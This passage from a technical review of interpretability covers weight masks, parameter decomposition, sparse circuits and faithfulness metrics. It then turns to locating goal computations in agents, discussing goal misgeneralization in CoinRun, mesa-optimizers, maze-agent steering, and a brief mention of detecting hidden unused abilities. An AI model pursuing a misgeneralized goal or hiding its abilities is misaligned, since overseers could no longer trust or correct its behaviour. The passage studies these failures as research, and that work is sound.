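The second sum still works under the inverted mask, without any of the weights that the first mask kept, so the networks had apparently learned addition twice. The first sum fails under the inverted mask, but this is not very informative because that mask also cuts the connections to the first pair's input and output units.

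In a network that had to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, using the same input and output units, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the computations are. If this holds more widely, finding the weights a function uses in one context may not reveal the weights it uses in another.

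Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. After the networks had learned every kind of command, the researchers trained masks on a set that contained "jump" only on its own. The masked networks did badly on combinations such as "jump twice". The researchers infer that the original networks had used separate weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule. That is possible, but the masks were trained on the narrower set, so they may have kept a shortcut that was enough for those commands and discarded a general rule that the full network used.

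### Splitting the weights into components

A mask keeps or deletes each weight whole, so it can't divide one weight between two functions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of components with the same number of entries. A weight of 0.7 might consist of 0.5 from one component and 0.2 from another.

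They train the components to add up to the original weights, while using as few as possible on each input and keeping each one simple, meaning that it spans few layers and few directions. For each input, their method estimates every component's influence from gradients, runs the network with only the k most influential components, and adjusts these to reproduce the original output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error. But someone has to choose k in advance, the gradient-based estimates of influence can be wrong, and each component takes as much memory as the whole network.

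*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaces the gradients and the fixed k with a learned prediction of what one can remove:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ. Each piece reads the activations along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
2. For each input x, use small auxiliary networks to predict the importance g_c(x) of every piece, from 0 to 1.
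3. Multiply each piece by

   m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c,

   where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays whole, one with an importance of 0.6 keeps at least 60 percent of its size, and one with an importance of 0 can shrink to any fraction.
4. Run the network with the changed weights, and train the pieces and the predictions together to minimise

   ‖W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ‖² + β₁ D(changed output, original output) + β₂ Σ |g_c(x)|^p,

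   where D measures the distance between the outputs, and β₁, β₂ and p are settings. (The full method averages the first term over all the weights and adds a version of the second that changes one layer at a time.)

The best solution gives high importance only to pieces that the output depends on. Calling every piece important would preserve the output but make the last term as large as possible, while calling none important would make that term zero but expose every piece to random shrinking.

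The simplest test used a network that stores five features in two dimensions, so its weight matrix has five columns, one for each feature. Of the method's 20 available components, five matched the columns almost exactly in direction and size, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The older method's components were about 10 percent too small.

The two methods disagreed about another toy network, which computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Both split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. For the weights leading out, the older method found about 100 parts, whereas the newer one found a single block of 50 pieces that are active together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes the older result to a poor choice of k. That is plausible, but both decompositions had looked successful, and in a network with unknown mechanisms it would be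 harder to tell which was correct.

### Removal in any combination

Two pieces whose effects cancel would pass a test that removes all the unimportant pieces at once and checks the output a single time, although that test would take less computation. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the score of some word and the other subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged. But if random shrinking leaves 20 percent of the first and 90 percent of the second, the score changes by 0.6 − 2.7 = −2.1, so both pieces count as important under the stricter test.

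*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a decomposition that passes the single check but is only a lookup table, which one could construct without looking inside the network. It has one component for each training example, which gives the right output on that example, and a last component that makes the total equal the original weights. On each example, removing everything except that example's component leaves the output exactly right. The decomposition fails as soon as random fractions of the other components stay in place.

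Random fractions can still miss harmful combinations. Suppose 10,000 unimportant pieces each push a score up or down by 0.01, half in each direction. Removing an independent random fraction of each piece typically changes the score by only about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel, but removing only the 5,000 pieces that push the score up lowers it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add an adversary, which adjusts the fractions step by step to do as much damage as possible, and train the decomposition to withstand it.

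They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, excluding the token embeddings, into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and the model needed 205 on average at each token position. The table gives the loss on new text and the share of the original model's training needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training |
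|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, whole | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random fractions of the unimportant pieces | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing random fractions of the unimportant pieces did less damage than removing them completely, since on average half of each piece stays in place. The stricter test must hold for every combination, and an average over random combinations can look much better than the worst case. The adversary moved the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 with 20 steps of adjustment, 3.8 with 80 steps, and 40.2 with 320. The pieces that the method classifies as unimportant can therefore still change the output completely in certain combinations.

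Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. An adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits that an input doesn't use, and requiring a decomposition to withstand this might rule out descriptions that are right for practical purposes. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, but suggest considering which ablations someone might realistically perform.

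The pieces found in attention layers usually spanned several heads, so ablating one head at a time in this model would remove parts of several computations without removing any of them completely.

The method is also sensitive to its details. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a higher penalty on importance had seemed to split one mechanism into many. A post announcing the newer *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* attributes this to a mathematical bug that apparently let importance values go below zero.

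### Networks trained with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained networks intended to be easier to take apart. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing how many they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the researchers trained a mask over nodes, meaning single neurons and channels for reading from or writing to the residual stream. They replaced each deleted node's activation with its average over the training data and looked for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss below a target. At the same target loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from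 an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The neurons and attention channels involved have only 41 connections in total, so little else passes through them.

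Across the tasks, the circuits were sufficient, since the loss stayed low when the researchers replaced everything else in the network. Performance fell severely when they ablated only the circuit, so the circuits were also necessary and the rest of the network contained no full backup for them.

Stronger evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and produces two closing brackets when the average is high, which usually means the list is nested. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit that fit the original task only by accident would be unlikely to predict a new error.

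*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change onto the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. This shows that the two representations correspond, but the ordinary model could still compute its own differently.

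### Keeping only the strongest activations

A large model trained in the usual way may already use few of its neurons at a time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Goodfire, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its many MLP blocks. Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in those blocks on each run raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

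Different neurons have the strongest activations on different inputs, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the model could lose 92 percent of its neurons. It suggests that most of what a neuron does can be explained from the few occasions when it responds strongly. Tigges and colleagues tested this by writing a short description of what each neuron does. Using the descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that a neuron responds to from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the neuron was ablated, that model's imitation of its strong activations undid 73 percent of the damage that any such imitation could repair.

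Part of the result is expected, because removing a weak activation is a smaller change than removing a strong one. The test also removes one set of activations for each input, so the weak ones could include contributions that matter individually but cancel each other out when removed together. A small average rise in loss can also hide a large decline in some rarely used ability, as it does in pruned models.

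### Several circuits for one behaviour

Each of these searches returns a result, but a different result might have passed the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough for them to try every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each of its circuits alone, without the other neurons and connections, and 85 gave the correct output every time.

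They then tried to describe the neurons of each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per circuit. For example, a neuron whose activation equals the number of its inputs that are on (0, 1 or 2) is an OR gate if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a connection that never changes an answer, and the neuron in the example computes a sum, which neither gate describes. But a stricter test also left many candidates. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They required that swapping those neurons' activations between inputs always change the output as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 ways to meet this requirement, including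 at least one for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions that explained a network rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as networks had to compute more functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because less of the network was spare. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the choice to one.

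Parameter decomposition's stricter requirements rule out some of these alternatives, though not the choice between two fully redundant parts.

### The ablation helps to define the circuit

Faithfulness scores measure how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, but they also depend on how researchers remove everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. In the original study, this circuit had kept 87 percent of the full model's margin between the names. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100 percent. Replacing activations with values from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

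The circuit's score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89 percent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75 and 200, gives 138 percent. The original study used the first method, which can hide large errors because those in opposite directions cancel. On single prompts, a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent.

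Some of these differences arise because the ablations define different tasks. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a written program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection's only role is to carry each character's position to an attention head. Replacing its signal with one from another text changes nothing, since the positions are the same in every text, so by this test the connection is not part of the circuit. Replacing the signal with zero removes the positions, so the connection then counts as essential. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network because the reference circuit assumed zero ablation, while the searches used signals from other texts. With a matching reference, all three found the circuit perfectly.

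The same choice affects the sparse models. Gao and colleagues averaged over all the training data, so a circuit for closing strings can't rely on the averages to reflect the presence of a string. Averages over the task's own prompts would have included that information, so a smaller circuit might have passed.

Stating the replacement value settles disagreements of this kind, but not the ones Méloux and colleagues found, because their competing circuits all passed under the same rules. To choose between those circuits, researchers need inputs on which they predict different answers, such as the long lists in the case of the bracket circuit.

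## Finding the computation behind an agent's goals

Inputs on which rival explanations predict different behaviour also help researchers identify an agent's goal. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a game, often after learning from rewards. To find the computation behind its goal, researchers need to separate the parts that determine where the agent ends up from those that help it get there.

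### Redirection and damage

A computation is goal-relevant if changing it redirects the agent towards a different outcome while leaving its skill intact. After such a change, an agent that used to collect coins might cross the same obstacles just as well but run past the coins to the exit. Other computations only make the agent competent, and without them it falls into pits or walks into walls and doesn't achieve any particular outcome.

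We can't tell these cases apart by a drop in reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for each coin. We run it on 100 levels with one coin each, before and after removing each of two parts.

| Part removed | Collects the coin | Reaches the exit without it | Gets stuck or dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Obstacle detector | 30 | 2 | 68 |
| Coin detector | 30 | 65 | 5 |

Average reward falls from 9 to 3 in both cases, so the two parts would look equally important in an ablation study that recorded only reward.

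Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the distinction more precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the path an agent takes. One explanation is that the agent pursues some reward function R. The other is that it is a device d, which follows fixed rules without a goal. Their probabilities are

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d),

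where η gives the prior weight of each reward function or device. If p_agt is larger, the behaviour counts as goal-directed, even if it earns no reward.

They tried this on simulated paths in a small grid. When the goal moved, one agent still went directly to the goal's old location, and the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was goal-directed. Another agent got stuck when its starting position changed, and the formula gave a probability of 0.07 that it was goal-directed. Researchers could make the same comparison before and after an ablation, but they would need a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

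A model that performs poorly may also have an ability it isn't using, and auditors have used noise to distinguish this from a lack of ability.

### Should a goal be robust?

Robustness to perturbation seems more promising as evidence for goals than for most features. If an agent pursues one goal in many situations, many later computations should use the representation of that goal, and an error in it would affect all of them. Training should therefore make the representation robust to noise. Removing the representation should also change the agent's behaviour a great deal.

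However, an agent in a maze also needs to know where the walls are in every situation, so a robust and widely read representation could just as well be part of a skill as a goal. A network may also resist noise by having extra copies of a representation, so removing one copy would have little effect, as with the dormant backups in GPT-2 small. Or the goal may be spread over many components, and the few weights that reinforcement learning visibly changes don't reliably indicate where it is.

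An agent may not need a variable to represent a goal that never changes. If it always moves right, its weights can favour that action directly. Even if some activation represents the goal, mean ablation will not change it, because a constant activation already equals its mean.

Finally, a goal may be active only rarely. Suppose a computation lowers the loss by 3 nats on one input in 10,000 and has no effect on the others. Its average contribution is

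3 / 10,000 = 0.0003 nats.

Suppose the computation behind an agent's goals is active on one input in 10,000 and contributes 3 nats when active. Its average contribution is 0.0003 nats, so a search that discards every component averaging less than 0.01 nats will remove it, while keeping a component that contributes 0.02 nats on every input. The computation would have to be active on one input in 300 to reach the threshold. Measuring the largest effect instead of the average helps only if the sample includes an input on which the computation is active. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90 percent chance of containing none, and a 95 percent chance of at least one requires about 30,000.

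This matters because two goals may lead to the same behaviour on nearly all inputs, so the computation that chooses between them affects behaviour only when they conflict.

### Two goals that fit the same training

In the game CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "collect the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same behaviour. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it had not learned to ignore coins completely. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

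These experiments changed the levels and left the network alone, so they revealed a goal without redirecting it. Changing the levels can also distinguish between other possible goals. After training an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, the researchers gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned to follow colour rather than shape.

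In CoinRun, they also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet its critic, the output that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Anyone who took the critic's decoded estimate for the agent's goal would therefore have been wrong.

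Ablations on the original training levels would not have revealed any of this, because an agent that stops before the coin also stops before the end of the level. A winning ticket from an agent trained on these levels could likewise earn the full reward while pursuing either goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows why rare conflicts matter for training too. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward an agent gets. If the coin and the end of the level are in different places on one level in 10,000, and choosing wrongly reduces the reward by 10, the average loss is only 0.001, but the regret on that level is 10. The paper shows that an agent can approximately maximise average reward and still pursue the wrong goal, while training that minimises the largest expected regret rules this out. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods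 prevented this more effectively than training on random levels, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

More skill does not correct an agent's wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent planning towards the wrong goal may pursue it more competently if its predictions about the world improve.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

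*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of another agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese about 71 percent of the time.

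Halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to positions in the maze. In 11 of these channels, the active positions followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. The researchers then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the point of choice changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

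They then set a single activation, out of 32,768 at that layer, to a large positive value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure their control over the agent, they took the geometric mean of its probabilities of taking each step on the direct path to a target square. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those values, the agent would have a 1.3 or 2.6 percent chance of following a ten-step path without deviating, so their control was partial. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

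The agent has to navigate to reach a chosen square, so the successful edits redirected it and left its skill largely intact. It is less clear that they changed its goal. The channels seem to represent where the cheese is, and an agent with a fixed goal of reaching cheese would also go to the wrong place if it were wrong about the cheese's location.

Other experiments support this interpretation. The researchers computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the agent's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent seek the cheese less, often as if the cheese were hidden, but adding it did not make the agent seek the cheese more. The vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. To show that an edit changed what the agent seeks, the edited agent would have to pass cheese that it still represents and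 go somewhere else.

A second vector may have come closer to this. Mini and colleagues computed it by altering a maze so that a path led further into the top-right corner. Adding the vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. They suggest that the vector raises the priority of going to the corner, but it could just make the maze appear to extend further.

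### Redirecting a plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards alone. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a plan of the agent's moves and pushes.

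The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. They tried to steer the agent onto the long one by adding the probes' vectors to its activations at selected squares. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar size.

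| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set to another. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance along the short route are enough to make the agent take the other one. The probes' vectors still did much better in most cases. The intervention changed only the agent's plan for getting the boxes onto the targets. Its skill and goal were intact, since the boxes ended up there by either route.

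In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared damage with redirection in a similar network. They found that single channels hold parts of the plan. One channel, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. When they erased the information that 59 such path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. These results show that the path channels matter for solving puzzles, but erasing the agent's plan only makes it less competent.

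Editing the movement channels to favour a different direction made the agent move as intended in 88.1 percent of cases. For two groups of channels that represent only the next move, the figures were 98.9 and 99.7 percent. Changing a single action is a poor test for a goal, because variables closer to the output control the action more reliably, and overwriting the output itself would always succeed. An edit is stronger evidence about a goal if it changes where the agent ends up after many steps, while the agent still finds its own way around obstacles.

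Taufeeque and colleagues also increased the network's skill without changing its goal. They made the plan-extending weights 1.4 times as large, which allowed an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a level on a 40 × 40 board.

They regard the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a learned goal through its own internal search. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, and the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, but this preference does not seem to have its own variable. The path channels do not represent a route's length. The network extends both routes a few squares at a time, and the shorter one usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the other. Researchers who looked only for an activation representing "shorter is better" would miss this preference.

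A more direct test of the agent's main goal would be to edit the channels that represent the targets and see whether the agent pushes boxes onto empty squares.

### Ablating a robot's controller

An earlier study, *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019), examined agents that each had to move a simulated robot arm, either Fetch or Jaco, to a red ball. The agents used camera images and, in some cases, joint positions. The researchers set channels in the image-processing layers to zero one at a time and measured how often the arm reached the ball.

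Ablation barely affected the Fetch agents, while its effects on the Jaco agents varied. In one case, the success rate fell from 81 to 72 percent. The results did not support Dai and colleagues' expectation that training with randomly changing colours and textures would make the agents more redundant and so less sensitive to ablation.

These tests measured only success, so the nine-point drop is evidence of damage. They could not have shown redirection, because the scene had no second object to reach for.

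Dai and colleagues also added other objects in separate tests without ablation. A red cube lowered the success rate of Jaco agents trained without random colours from 99.5 percent to about 26 percent. A blue ball lowered it to 72 or 91 percent, depending on whether the agent could sense its joints. They infer that these agents mainly detect large red areas. They could have tested whether any channel determines which object the arm reaches by ablating channels with the cube in view and recording the arm's choice.

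### Language-model agents

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move through grids written as text. A nonlinear probe on the model's activations could classify about 70 percent of the cells correctly and locate the goal to within two squares on average.

To test whether the model used this information, they took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other. Copying at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, while copying at all layers always did. When both grids required the same move, the model still made it in all 144 runs, so the copying did not simply damage the model.

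However, copying the activations at every layer for the tokens that describe the grid is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, so it redirects the model without showing where the goal is represented. The failures at single layers fit the researchers' view that the information is distributed across layers, since a patch at one layer may leave other copies available to later tokens.

The study also tried to tell whether wrong moves came from mistaken beliefs or from the lack of a goal. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid the probe decoded. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because there are only four moves and more than one can be right. In another test, the model could take either of two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. It picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time, so it may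 have had some bias toward keys that the task did not call for.

Tests on other language-model agents also have to distinguish steering that redirects the agent to the intended action from steering that merely disrupts its behavior. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) counts changes to the intended action separately from changes to any other action, and compares the effect of steering with that of a random direction of the same size. A nonlinear probe on the model's activations at up to 12 of its last reasoning tokens predicted how firmly the model had settled on an action, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. But if steering at those tokens fails to produce the intended action, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use this information, because no steering direction is known to work in this model.

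*STAGE* (2026) shows the same difference by measuring distances between actions in OpenVLA, a model that turns images and written instructions into robot movements. It patched one layer with activations copied from a prompt with a different target. On average, the patch moved the action by 1.135, nearly as much as the 1.290 between the original action and the action for the new target. But the patched action was 1.344 from the action for the new target, slightly further than before. The patch disturbed the movement without redirecting it toward the new target, which the size of the change alone would not have shown.

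Information can also be easy to read from a model's activations without controlling its choice. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined language models trained by reinforcement learning to play board games. It used 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves, which makes them good conflict inputs. In the middle layers, training moved the information about whose turn it was away from the direction along which activations varied most, though probes could still read it perfectly. The direction that represented whose turn it was in those layers did not control the move by itself.

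Redirection has worked better for the short-term goal of completing a rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), copying activations from a couplet with a different rhyme made models end the second line with that rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this worked at the last word of the first line until around layer 30, and at the line break after that. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the effect stayed at the last word, and copying activations at the line break did little. Testing only the line break would have missed the effect in two of the three models.

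The effect of steering can also depend on context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) steered a model along a direction that made it answer "yes" more often in simple contexts. For questions about chakras, steering along that direction had opposite effects in an empty context and after a full conversation. So a direction that redirects an agent on one set of prompts may not represent the same goal on others.

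### Designs that bear on goals

Researchers could combine these methods on the maze agent. They would put the cheese far from the corner so that the two candidate goals require different routes. After editing a suspected goal representation, they would record whether the agent reaches the cheese, the corner or neither. In mazes where the agent used to choose the cheese, they would count a direct trip to the corner as redirection and wandering as damage. Random edits of the same size would show how often each outcome occurs when the edit doesn't target the goal.

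Researchers could then block the new route. An agent with a new destination should look for a detour, whereas one that had only a few of its moves changed will probably get stuck. Trying the edit from many starting points would test this further. To distinguish a new goal from a mistaken belief, they would also check that the network still represents the cheese in its real position.

Researchers could test whether the network has other copies of the goal by ablating all 11 cheese channels together, searching the damaged network for others that track the cheese, and ablating those too. If the agent still went to the cheese, something that remained in the network would have to be guiding it. If it went efficiently to the corner in every maze, the removed channels would have been needed for seeking cheese but not for navigation. If the cheese were in the corner, as in training, the test could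 not distinguish these outcomes, because both goals lead to the same square.
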